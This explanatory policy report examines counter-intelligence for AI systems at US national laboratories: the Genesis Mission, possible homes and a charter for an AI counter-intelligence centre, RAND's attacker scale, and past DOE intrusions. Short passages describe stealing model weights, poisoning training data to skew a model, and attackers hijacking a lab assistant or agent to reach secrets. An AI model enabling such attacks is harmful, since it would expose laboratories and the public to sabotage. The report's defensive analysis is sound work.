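# Counter-intelligence for AI systems in national laboratories

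## National laboratories, their AI systems and what counter-intelligence means

Counter-intelligence is the work of identifying, understanding, deceiving and stopping foreign intelligence services and others who spy, steal or sabotage for them. National laboratories, meaning government-funded research laboratories, have needed it since the Second World War, when Soviet agents took atomic bomb designs from Los Alamos. They now also have artificial intelligence (AI) systems to guard. They train their own models, run models supplied by companies, and use scientific and weapons-related data in both. As of July 2026, the United States had no dedicated counter-intelligence framework for AI, so a dedicated AI counter-intelligence centre ("the centre") is a design assembled from existing offices, bills and proposals.

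### The laboratories and their two kinds of work

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, which do research that requires machines universities and companies rarely have. Fermilab, near Chicago, runs particle accelerators. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory studies fusion, Idaho National Laboratory develops nuclear reactors, and Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley work across materials, biology, physics and computing. DOE operated the world's three fastest supercomputers as of September 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). It funds the laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of them; the University of California, for instance, manages Lawrence Berkeley. Most of the people who hold keys and passwords therefore work for a university or a company, which makes it less clear who vets them.

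Three of the 17 laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. They come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the stockpile. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. These laboratories therefore depend on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work, which is one reason they own such large computers.

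The laboratories do secret and open work close together. Livermore has El Capitan, a supercomputer that can model weapons effects, and a testbed where researchers check AI models meant for the civilian electricity grid. A scientist with a security clearance may also publish in open journals. The Energy Sciences Network, a high-speed research network, links all 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities with universities and institutes around the world, as its director, Inder Monga, explains in Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). User facilities are large instruments, such as X-ray sources, that outside researchers apply to use.

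Classified weapons systems stay on closed networks with no internet connection. But in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, the Washington research institute CSIS pointed out that AI training, scientific modelling and data preparation often happen in less restricted spaces around them. An intruder seeking a company's AI secrets could also pick up nuclear intelligence. CSIS inferred this risk from how the networks fit together and cited no case of it happening at a laboratory.

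### From simulations to a model

Suppose a materials group at a laboratory is looking for alloys that stay strong under radiation. DOE lists materials discovery among its uses of AI, but this example and its numbers are invented. The group has run 200,000 simulations on a supercomputer. Each calculates how the atoms in an alloy shift, given the alloy's composition and a temperature. One simulation uses part of the machine for hours, so the group wants a model that predicts the result in a fraction of a second.

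The model is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing 7 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program runs a batch of alloys through the model and compares each prediction with the simulated result. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight a little in that direction. After many rounds, the predictions come close to what a simulation would give, including for alloys that nobody has simulated.

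Everything the model can do is now stored in those weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model with some code that is usually short and fairly standard. At two bytes per weight, the file is 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick and takes about 19 minutes to send over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. The simulations used to train the model may have taken a year of supercomputer time.

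The finished file is also one of many. Long training runs can crash, so the program saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every six hours. A three-week run leaves 84 checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as good as the final model. Staff then make further copies for testing, backup and colleagues at other sites. Restricting access to the final file does very little to protect the model if the checkpoints are in a shared folder.

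Using a finished model is called inference. A computer loads the weights into memory, a researcher enters a composition, and the model returns a prediction. The laboratory builds a service around the model that checks accounts, passes questions and answers along, and keeps logs. The logs are sensitive too, because a list of the alloys that researchers at a weapons laboratory keep asking about gives a foreign intelligence service a fair idea of what the laboratory is working on.

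The AI pipeline consists of the data, code, software packages, computers, training runs, stored copies of the model, and the service that answers users. Much of it comes from outside the laboratory, because researchers download packages that strangers maintain and buy chips from commercial suppliers. The large language models that companies such as OpenAI sell are built in the same way, but they train on text instead of alloy data and have far more weights.

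### The Genesis Mission and its platform

The largest effort to put such pipelines into the laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He directed DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, a single system joining supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers are to use it to train "foundation models", which cover a whole scientific field, and to build AI agents, which use tools, files and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks.

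Trump required the Secretary of Energy to run the platform in line with the rules on classified information, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity. The secretary had 120 days to identify the first datasets and models, with records of where they came from, and to plan protections for data from universities, other agencies and companies. Outside collaborators must follow uniform and stringent rules on data access, and the secretary must set procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of anyone who seeks access.

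These duties concern rules and barriers. Trump did not assign anyone in the order to find out which foreign intelligence services are trying to get past them. The six subjects of the secretary's annual report to the president, which range from the platform's capabilities to partnerships with industry, do not include attacks or losses. The secretary can still report those elsewhere, and in secret.

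The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), issued for the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions and 20 participating federal agencies. By then the department had begun writing "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" for the same systems. The Genesis Mission Consortium, the Mission's group of outside partners, grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70 in November, as the journalist Wilkinson reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

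The platform is less mature than those figures suggest. DOE has unveiled it, and more than 450 people attended a hackathon where research teams began connecting their work to it. But Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Mission, told Wilkinson that making existing datasets fit for AI still required a huge amount of effort. The delay helps defenders, because it is much easier to record where a dataset came from and who may access it before 369 institutions begin training models on it than afterwards. Whether anyone does so may depend on funding. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and in late November the laboratories were operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law.

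The American Science Cloud sits underneath the platform and supports unclassified research. Accounts of its progress differ. Berkeley Lab dates its launch to October 2025, and GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reported in August that a first funding round gave 342 organisations access. But the Department of Energy's own page, *American Science Cloud*, said that science teams were using early prototypes and that full deployment was still to come. Most likely, the project began in 2025 and parts of it were in use by the summer of 2026, but the complete service did not yet exist.

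In the Science Cloud, data and computers stay at their home laboratories, and researchers move between them under a common identity and set of rules, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery*. Monga says the sites currently require dozens of different login systems. A shared login gives defenders a single place to set rules and notice odd behaviour, but it also means that a thief with one stolen account may reach many sites. Which effect is stronger depends on how tightly administrators limit each account's permissions. CSIS, writing before the architecture was settled, wanted identity checks for every member and the most sensitive data kept inside the laboratories.

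### Company models on laboratory machines

Companies supply much of the Mission's equipment. In October 2026 eleven of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. This has complicated ownership. Oak Ridge operates the new Lux supercomputer and provides its data, space and power, but leases the machine under a joint investment with AMD, a laboratory official told GovCIO Media & Research in *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*.

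The arrangement extends to secret work. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information classified up to Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design.

Los Alamos is the clearest case of a company's model inside a weapons laboratory. Under an agreement with OpenAI, the laboratory planned to move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. By August 2025 the move was complete and Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The research there includes the ageing of plutonium, according to ExecutiveGov. Which model Venado runs in late 2026 is not public. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* refers only to "advanced reasoning models".

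A laboratory can also send its questions to a model in a company's own data centre. A workflow diagram in the slides of Argonne National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026) includes one language model served from the cloud and one on the premises. When the model runs at the laboratory, as on Venado, laboratory staff must guard the company's most valuable file, the model's weights, on a government machine. If the model runs at the company instead, the laboratory's questions and documents go there, and a spy on the company's payroll may be able to read them. In either case, an investigator who follows a leak will soon need the other party's records and cooperation.

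### Three jobs that people confuse

Cybersecurity staff find and fix weaknesses in computer systems. They patch software, manage passwords, divide networks and remove intruders, and they can do most of this without knowing who the intruders are.

DOE does a good deal of AI security research, which studies how models fail. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the department develops adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately attack a model to see what it reveals or gets wrong, and builds testbeds for trying out new AI tools safely. The Argonne slides also list securing model weights and the records that trace where data came from among the Mission's research topics.

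Counter-intelligence officers try to find out who is attacking, what the attackers want, whom they have recruited, and how to mislead or stop them. DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence does this work for the whole department.

Suppose a valid account copies six checkpoints of the alloy model to an outside server one night. The cybersecurity team will want to shut the account and block the server within minutes. An AI security researcher will ask whether the thief can extract the original simulations from the weights, and whether the copies left behind are still intact. A counter-intelligence officer will want to know whether someone stole the account holder's password or recruited the account holder. The officer will also check whether any intelligence service behind the theft has approached other alloy researchers, at conferences or through job offers. The officer may even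 ask the cybersecurity team to leave the account open and monitored for a week, with doctored files in the folder.

The last request shows why one team cannot simply absorb the other. Someone must have the authority to decide whether to close the hole immediately, which protects the data, or leave it open and watch it, which may expose a whole network of agents but risks losing more data.

Even very good cybersecurity would not make the counter-intelligence officer unnecessary, because a scientist recruited by an intelligence service does not need to exploit a security flaw. The scientist is a permitted user opening permitted files, and only knowledge of the scientist or the service reveals that anything is wrong. Good cybersecurity would still leave the officer less to do, and a laboratory that has not secured its checkpoints should do that first.

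Motive also matters because, as CSIS warned, a government might mistake commercial spying near a weapons laboratory for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and retaliate far more heavily than the theft deserved. Unlike a patch, evidence of what the intruder wanted might prevent that mistake, although attribution is hard and often arrives late.

### Theft, tampering and a way in

Theft is the most familiar of the three harms the centre would exist to prevent. A foreign service that copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it, and one that copies the training data can build a model of its own. The laboratory may never notice, since the original stays in place. CSIS expects countries that lag in computing power to want unreleased weights and training data most.

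Tampering leaves the model in place but makes it wrong. If someone altered 500 of the 200,000 alloy simulations (0.25%), the trained model might overrate one alloy and do well on everything else. Engineers could build with that alloy for years before a part failed, and they would probably check the metal for defects before they suspected the model.

An attacker can also use an AI system to reach other secrets, and may have no interest in the model itself. A laboratory assistant built on a language model needs access to documents to answer questions about them, and an AI agent needs accounts on several systems to do its work. An attacker who takes control of either one gains the same access, which at a weapons laboratory may be far more valuable than the model's weights.

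## Deciding where the centre sits and what powers it has

The first decision is which part of government the centre belongs to, because that determines most of its legal powers. FBI agents can ask a judge for a search warrant, and DOE's counter-intelligence officers can enter a laboratory and ask for its access logs, but neither group can easily do the other's job. A centre without either power would be limited mostly to writing reports.

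### The gap, and the quantum precedent

On 21 July 2026 several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counter-intelligence had fallen behind. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counter-terrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House had told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but had not set up a counter-intelligence framework for it like the one it had just ordered for quantum research.

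The witnesses spoke mainly about companies, but their warning also applies to the laboratories, which run those companies' models and depend on the same overstretched agencies.

The government has done more since July. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to reach out to groups ranging from consumers and religious organisations to AI companies, so espionage can be only part of its work. In December the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, announced that it was helping AI companies against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026).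 That announcement concerned companies and did not settle who should lead at the laboratories.

Counter-intelligence for quantum research sits in the FBI. In June 2026, Trump ordered the FBI's director to propose how many staff were needed to expand the existing Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team (Federal Register, 2026). The director had to consult seven other departments and agencies, including DOE and the NSA, and report within 60 days. The team coordinates protection against spies and hackers and passes threat information to agencies, companies and universities. Any other agency that wants to give quantum researchers security advice must first coordinate with the team, so that researchers do not get conflicting advice.

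The team came out of the National Counterintelligence Task Force (IoT World Today, *FBI Warns of Foreign Adversary Threat to Quantum Technology*). The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the team as led by the FBI with the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the NSA. Trump did less than the word "framework" suggests. He named a lead agency, gave researchers one point of contact and asked for a staffing plan, but he gave the team no new investigative powers, and its growth depends on money from Congress.

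A president could sign an AI version of the quantum directive within weeks, but it would fit less well. Michael McLaughlin, a former counter-intelligence chief in the military's Cyber National Mission Force, called quantum research a "soft target" in Nextgov/FCW's *White House expected to direct intelligence agencies to protect quantum research* (2026). The field is small, open and valuable, he said, and a rival can recruit a researcher, win over a supplier or buy a laboratory. A small team can get to know a field of that size, but AI would be harder to cover. The Genesis Mission alone has projects at hundreds of institutions, and its most sensitive models run on classified machines that an outside team cannot simply visit.

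### What happened at Los Alamos

DOE has reorganised its counter-intelligence before. In the mid-1990s American officials concluded that China had obtained secrets about the W88, a modern nuclear warhead, and they came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. In February 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which created an Office of Counterintelligence at DOE. An FBI veteran ran it and reported directly to the Secretary of Energy.

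The affair became public in March 1999, when Lee lost his job. Investigators found that he had copied weapons simulation codes onto an unsecured network and portable tapes, much as a thief would copy a model's checkpoints today. But prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised to him.

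The Lee case bears directly on the centre's powers. In 1997 the FBI's director told DOE that the investigation no longer required leaving Lee in place, but Lee kept his access to secrets until December 1998. The FBI ran the investigation while DOE controlled his access, and neither acted for more than a year.

In June 1999 a panel of presidential advisers under the former senator Warren Rudman criticised the tangled lines of authority at the Department of Energy (DOE) and recommended a semi-independent nuclear agency. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and gave it its own counter-intelligence office. DOE then had two such offices, one for the weapons laboratories and one for the rest of the department, and reviewers criticised that split too. In 2006 DOE combined intelligence and counter-intelligence in one office, and Congress allowed that office to absorb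 NNSA's counter-intelligence office.

That office, now the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, still has basic work to do. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026, the House and Senate committees told the office's director to make sure that all DOE personnel report trips to countries such as China before they leave and, if the office asks, attend briefings before the trip and debriefings after it. The instruction covers personnel "of the Department", and someone will have to settle whether that includes the contractors' employees, who make up most of the laboratories' staff.

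### Four possible homes

The hypothetical theft of alloy checkpoints in the previous section is useful for comparing the candidates because nobody yet knows whether the account holder is a victim or a spy.

DOE's office has the best access. Its officers know the laboratories, can hold the clearances for nuclear weapons data, and work for the department that writes the laboratories' contracts. They could have the access logs and the account holder's travel reports by morning. The laboratories also employ people who can tell the officers how valuable a checkpoint is. The office cannot arrest anyone or search a home, so it would have to call the FBI. A 1994 law requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately when classified information may have reached a foreign power, but the alloy model is unclassified, so that duty may not apply.

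The office also has little reach beyond the laboratory's contracts. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee that much strategically important technology has moved from government sites into private companies. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he therefore calls for a joint technology mission led by the intelligence agencies, with DOE as one of several participants, and for a graduated partnership with companies.

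Recent allegations about Nvidia, the Genesis Mission's largest donor of tools and credits, support the same conclusion. *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Eichensehr, 2026) recounts that US officials suspected a woman allegedly involved with the company's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence. DOE's officers have no authority to investigate a supplier's executives. They also work for a Secretary of Energy whom the president expects to get the Genesis platform running quickly, which may make it harder for them to recommend a delay.

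The NSA offers more technical skill. Its AI Security Center, founded to bring together the agency's scattered AI security work, is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center and is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, its mission is to promote secure AI in the defence industry and in "national security systems", meaning government computers for classified or military work. General Paul Nakasone, the director who founded the NSA centre, listed national laboratories among its partners in the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, said it could also help protect intellectual property, as the 315th Airlift Wing reported. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff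 to test the most advanced models by attacking them.

In the alloy case, NSA analysts might recognise the outside server, because they watch foreign networks, but they could not question the account holder. The NSA has no power of arrest, and the law tightly restricts its surveillance of Americans. The NSA's centre defines its subject as the security of data, models and the way developers build them, which does not easily cover a recruited scientist.

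The NSA also has interests of its own, because part of its job is to break codes. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause, VandeHei reported. One reason was the counter-intelligence concern that China might steal the work. The NSA has considered requiring security clearances for such research and a first look at significant results, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency denies slowing anyone down. A laboratory scientist who found a weakness might still hesitate to report it to an office whose parent agency could want to keep it secret and use it.

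Legislators seem inclined to build on the NSA's centre anyway. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence voted for a fiscal year 2027 bill that would write the centre into law and expand it, and the Senate's S. 4615 includes an NSA pilot for sharing threat information.

The FBI has the legal powers that the other two lack. Its agents lead espionage investigations inside the United States, obtain warrants, run informants and make arrests. In the alloy case they could interview the account holder and, with a court's approval, seize a home computer. The FBI could also use the quantum team as a model. But its agents would depend on the laboratory for access to its classified networks, and probably for an explanation of what the checkpoints can do.

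The larger doubt is whether the government has enough capacity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), another Washington think tank, judged that shifting priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese theft. It also wanted the government to pre-empt theft instead of mainly investigating it afterwards. The House committee's 2027 bill would make the FBI account for what it spends on counter-intelligence and on counter-terrorism, which suggests that members cannot now see clearly how the money is divided.

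The fourth candidate would have outranked the others. Representative Rick Crawford, the committee's chairman, proposed a National Counterintelligence Center in Title III of H.R. 5167, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its head would have been confirmed by the Senate and reported to the director of national intelligence. The head could have carried out operations, ordered any intelligence agency to carry one out, or forbidden an agency to start one without agreement. Agencies would have had to open all their counter-intelligence files to the center and accept a liaison officer.

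They would also have had to give prompt notice of every investigation and every planned arrest, according to the accompanying report, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The attorney general would have kept the power to prosecute. Crawford also wanted to widen the legal definition of counter-intelligence beyond protecting against foreign spies to include deterring, disrupting, investigating and exploiting them.

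With powers like these, one official could have quickly ended the confusion over Lee's access. The drawback for the laboratories is that the national centre would have covered every kind of foreign spying, with no special duty towards AI, and its officers would have needed DOE's help to understand a training run.

The committee sent the bill to the full House on 28 November 2025. The following month, the U.S. Congress passed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which included a negotiated intelligence act that did not create the National Counterintelligence Center. The older and weaker National Counterintelligence and Security Center remains. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes it as the main authority for the national counter-intelligence strategy. A revival of the proposal looks unlikely soon because legislators have been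 trimming ODNI. In the same act, they closed one of ODNI's units and required a plan for the office's staffing.

DOE's office is the best of the four places to put a centre focused on the national laboratories. The FBI can lend it agents and the NSA can lend it analysts, who bring their skills and their agencies' powers with them. It would be much harder for another agency to get a weapons laboratory's trust and the right to read its records. Trump has also made the Secretary of Energy responsible for securing the Genesis platform. A centre meant mainly to protect AI companies would do better under the FBI or a national centre, because DOE has little standing with those companies.

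### Objections to a new body

Existing agencies can already work together without a new institution. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A new centre would also need scarce staff at a time when AI companies are hiring from American intelligence to defend themselves (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Officers who join the centre may leave gaps at the FBI or the NSA.

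Much of this is right, and it supports having a small centre. But agreeing on a public warning is easier than deciding during a theft whether to shut an account or watch it. The power to make that decision need not go to a new agency. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues argued in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) that governments must "establish or designate" lead institutions for their most sensitive assessments of AI threats. Their main subject was what hostile users might do with AI, not counter-intelligence, but designation would work here too. DOE could name a lead within its existing office, give it written powers and borrow most of the staff.

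A second worry is that another office would blur responsibility further. DOE's history supports this, because Congress responded to a scandal over divided authority by creating a second counter-intelligence office in the department. The centre would repeat that mistake if it merely "coordinated" officials who kept all their old powers. To avoid this, its founders would have to take specific decisions away from the officials who now make them, which will be unpopular, and record who makes them instead. The quantum order's rule that other agencies must coordinate with the FBI's team before approaching researchers is a mild version of this approach.

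Scientists fear instead that secrecy will spread from the weapons work into everything else, and a provision in the House committee's 2027 bill gives them reason to. Under it, national laboratories would lose money from the National Intelligence Program, which funds the intelligence agencies, unless they refused entry to every foreign individual from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. That would keep out visiting astronomers as well as spies. Suspicion also hurts recruitment. After Lee's arrest, an association of Asian American academics called on scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, which needed them.

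A centre could either narrow or widen the restrictions on a laboratory. Officers who know which few hundred files matter most can leave the rest of the laboratory alone, whereas officials without that knowledge tend to restrict whole nationalities or buildings. But lists of protected items usually grow, because nobody gets into trouble for adding to them. The most practical safeguard is to make every entry expire unless someone gives a reason to renew it.

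### How Britain divides the work

Britain has separated AI security research from counter-intelligence. In November 2024 the government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with initial funding of £8.2 million. The laboratory studies how attackers might exploit AI systems and how to defend them. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. MI5, the domestic security service, remains responsible for catching the people behind an attack. In April 2024 it briefed university heads on hostile states' attempts to steal research.

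Britain's weak point is its universities, where much of its AI research takes place. The Turing Institute's 2025 report found that awareness of the threat was patchy and that academics had little incentive to follow official guidance, since they advance by publishing. Under the remedies summarised in ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, universities would have to train new staff and research students in security as a condition of their grants, and assess the risks of AI research before publishing it. A trusted body would keep a central record of risks and of decisions about AI research, so that if one university refused a doubtful partner, others could learn from its decision.

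DOE is in a stronger position than the British government because it can write such duties into the contracts under which universities and companies run its laboratories. The central record is worth copying, since 17 laboratories could otherwise each vet the same visitor and reach different answers. The division of labour is also worth copying, because researchers who study attacks on AI need to publish and to hire from abroad, which is difficult inside a counter-intelligence office. Oak Ridge already has an AI security centre for that kind of research.

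### An illustrative charter

The centre's charter should spell out its limits as carefully as its powers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section that would limit domestic activities at a comparable body, the National Counterterrorism Center. The charter below is an illustration that no agency has adopted, and its numbers are invented.

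1. **Mission.** The centre identifies, misleads and stops foreign intelligence services, and anyone working for them, who try to steal, tamper with or exploit AI systems at the DOE laboratories. Each laboratory continues to run its own cybersecurity.

2. **Reporting line.** The centre belongs to DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. Its director reports to the head of that office, and may go straight to the Secretary of Energy if a laboratory refuses a request. Twice a year the director briefs the intelligence committees of both chambers, including on losses.

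3. **Protected list.** The centre's powers apply only to AI models, datasets and machines on a list that the secretary approves. Each entry lapses after 12 months unless the secretary renews it in writing.

4. **Records.** Laboratories hand over access logs, training records and security files for listed items within 24 hours of a request. Companies that supply models do the same where their contracts require it.

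5. **Open or shut.** The director may ask a laboratory to leave a suspect account open under watch for up to 72 hours. Only the secretary can extend this, after hearing the FBI's view. A laboratory may always cut off an account that is sending out nuclear weapons data.

6. **Duty to tell the FBI.** The centre informs the FBI within 24 hours when it suspects a foreign hand in the loss of a listed item, classified or not. Under a signed agreement, the FBI and the NSA tell the centre about any investigation that touches one.

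7. **Staff.** The centre has 60 people: 25 DOE counter-intelligence officers, 15 AI engineers on loan from the laboratories, 10 FBI agents, 6 NSA analysts and 4 lawyers, one of whom handles civil liberties. Loans last three years.

8. **Surveillance.** Centre staff may monitor laboratory accounts whose users have consented to monitoring as a condition of access. They may not intercept private communications, search homes or make arrests. The FBI does these things under its own legal authority, with a court order where the law requires one.

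9. **Grounds for an inquiry.** Nobody may open an inquiry into a person solely because of ancestry, nationality, religion, political views or lawful publications. When an inquiry clears someone, the centre tells that person's security office and deletes the file after a year, unless a court or the inspector general needs it.

10. **Inspection and expiry.** DOE's inspector general checks a sample of files every year and publishes an unclassified summary. The charter expires after five years unless the secretary renews it.

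## Working out who attacks and what to protect first

The illustrative charter limits the centre's powers to a list of protected models, datasets and machines. Somebody has to decide what goes on that list, because sixty people cannot watch every model at 17 laboratories. A threat assessment supports that decision by setting out, for each asset, who might attack it, what they would want, how they would probably get in, and how good the evidence is.

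An entry has to be narrow enough to turn out wrong. "China is interested in AI" is true, but a laboratory cannot act on it. An entry for the alloy model described earlier might read as follows, with every detail invented:

> A foreign intelligence service will probably (60 to 75%) try to copy the alloy training data before the group publishes its model in June. The most likely route is an outside collaborator's account, since 40 of the 52 people with access work elsewhere. Our confidence is low because we know of approaches to two researchers in the same field, but of none to this group. An approach to a group member would raise our estimate. If the group publishes in January instead, the service will have much less reason to steal the data.

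Readers easily confuse the probability of an attack with confidence in the evidence behind that estimate. When confidence is low, a single new interview might move the estimate from 70% to 30%. The last two sentences may be the most useful in practice, because someone can check them every month.

### RAND's scale of attackers

To judge what an attacker could do, the centre can use a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and collected 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from attacking out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers of AI developers by their resources into five categories, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defined a security level to match each.

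| Category | Typical operations | Level that would probably stop them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones attacking at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups making a moderate effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Large criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | SL4 |
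| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 |

The categories describe operations, and one organisation can run operations in several categories. An intelligence agency that scans thousands of companies for unpatched servers may be working at OC2. The same agency is working at OC5 when it spends years on one vital target, which even the most advanced states rarely do. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes organisations of more than 1,000 people, whose hackers attack the network while recruiters approach staff and other teams tamper with the hardware. An assessment therefore has to cover both which state is involved and how badly it wants the asset.

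Insiders belong to OC3. A disgruntled employee may have no hacking skill, but RAND judged that robust protection against insiders takes about as much investment as protection against a large criminal gang. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. This is a serious gap for the Genesis Mission, whose outside collaborators will hold valid accounts at hundreds of institutions.

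To build the levels, RAND asked experts how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score above 1 meant that the matching security level had to defend against that method. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for stronger attackers, so only SL4 and SL5 have to counter them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about the strongest states and about wiretaps, break-ins and recruited staff, the threats a weapons laboratory has most reason to worry about.

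The scale fits laboratories imperfectly. RAND considered only the theft of weights from the most advanced models, chiefly language models, and left out data poisoning. It also assumed that the weights fill terabytes, a size that makes theft easier to notice or prevent. The alloy model fills 14 gigabytes. If a limit on outgoing data made the theft of a two-terabyte model take a year, stealing the alloy model would take less than three days.

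Since 2024 the scale has entered the debate over whether the United States should run an AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. AI Frontiers first reported that Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, thought any such project would need SL5. It then published a correction stating that SL5 is necessary only if keeping out a state's top-priority operations is critical. Nevo also said that the strictest rules would affect only the small groups working directly on the most advanced models. A laboratory could easily make the same mistake of requiring SL5 for everything, because that feels prudent, and it would then spend its budget protecting models that nobody wants to steal.

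RAND described its scores as estimates of what was feasible at the time and expected the levels to need correcting. The spread of AI hacking tools in 2026 is a good reason to redo the scores.

### Intrusions since 2020

Hackers have got into DOE networks several times, usually through ordinary office software. No public account shows that they reached an AI model, its training data or the service around it.

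In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program, and customers installed the updates themselves. DOE and NNSA officials found suspicious activity in networks at Sandia and Los Alamos, and at the NNSA office that transports nuclear weapons, according to a Politico report relayed by Security Magazine. The attribution to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, is strong because the US government publicly blamed it in April 2021. It is not publicly known what, if anything, the intruders took from the two laboratories.

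In the summer of 2022, the Russian-linked group Cold River tried to trick scientists at Brookhaven, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore into entering their passwords on fake login pages. House committees asked for records, and an NNSA spokesperson told FedTech (2023) that there was no evidence of any effect on the agency's networks. That statement covers Livermore but not Brookhaven or Argonne, which belong to a different part of DOE. The British and American governments tied the group to Russia's FSB security service in 2023, but it was journalists who connected it with the three laboratories.

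The theft at Idaho National Laboratory in November 2023 is the clearest case of a loss. Intruders reached servers behind the laboratory's human-resources software, and TechRadar's *A top US nuclear energy testing facility has been hit* attributes the attack to the hacking group SiegedSec. The stolen data included staff addresses, Social Security numbers and bank details, according to CS Hub's *Data breach at US nuclear energy firm leaks sensitive employee information*. The laboratory confirmed the theft, but the attribution rests largely on the hackers' claim, which is weaker evidence than a government investigation.

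Attackers also used flaws in a popular software tool to reach a nuclear waste site and a contractor that serves Oak Ridge and other laboratories, according to Ponca City News' *Cyberattack hits US national lab, nuclear waste site*. The details match the June 2023 MOVEit campaign by Clop, a gang that steals files and demands money not to publish them.

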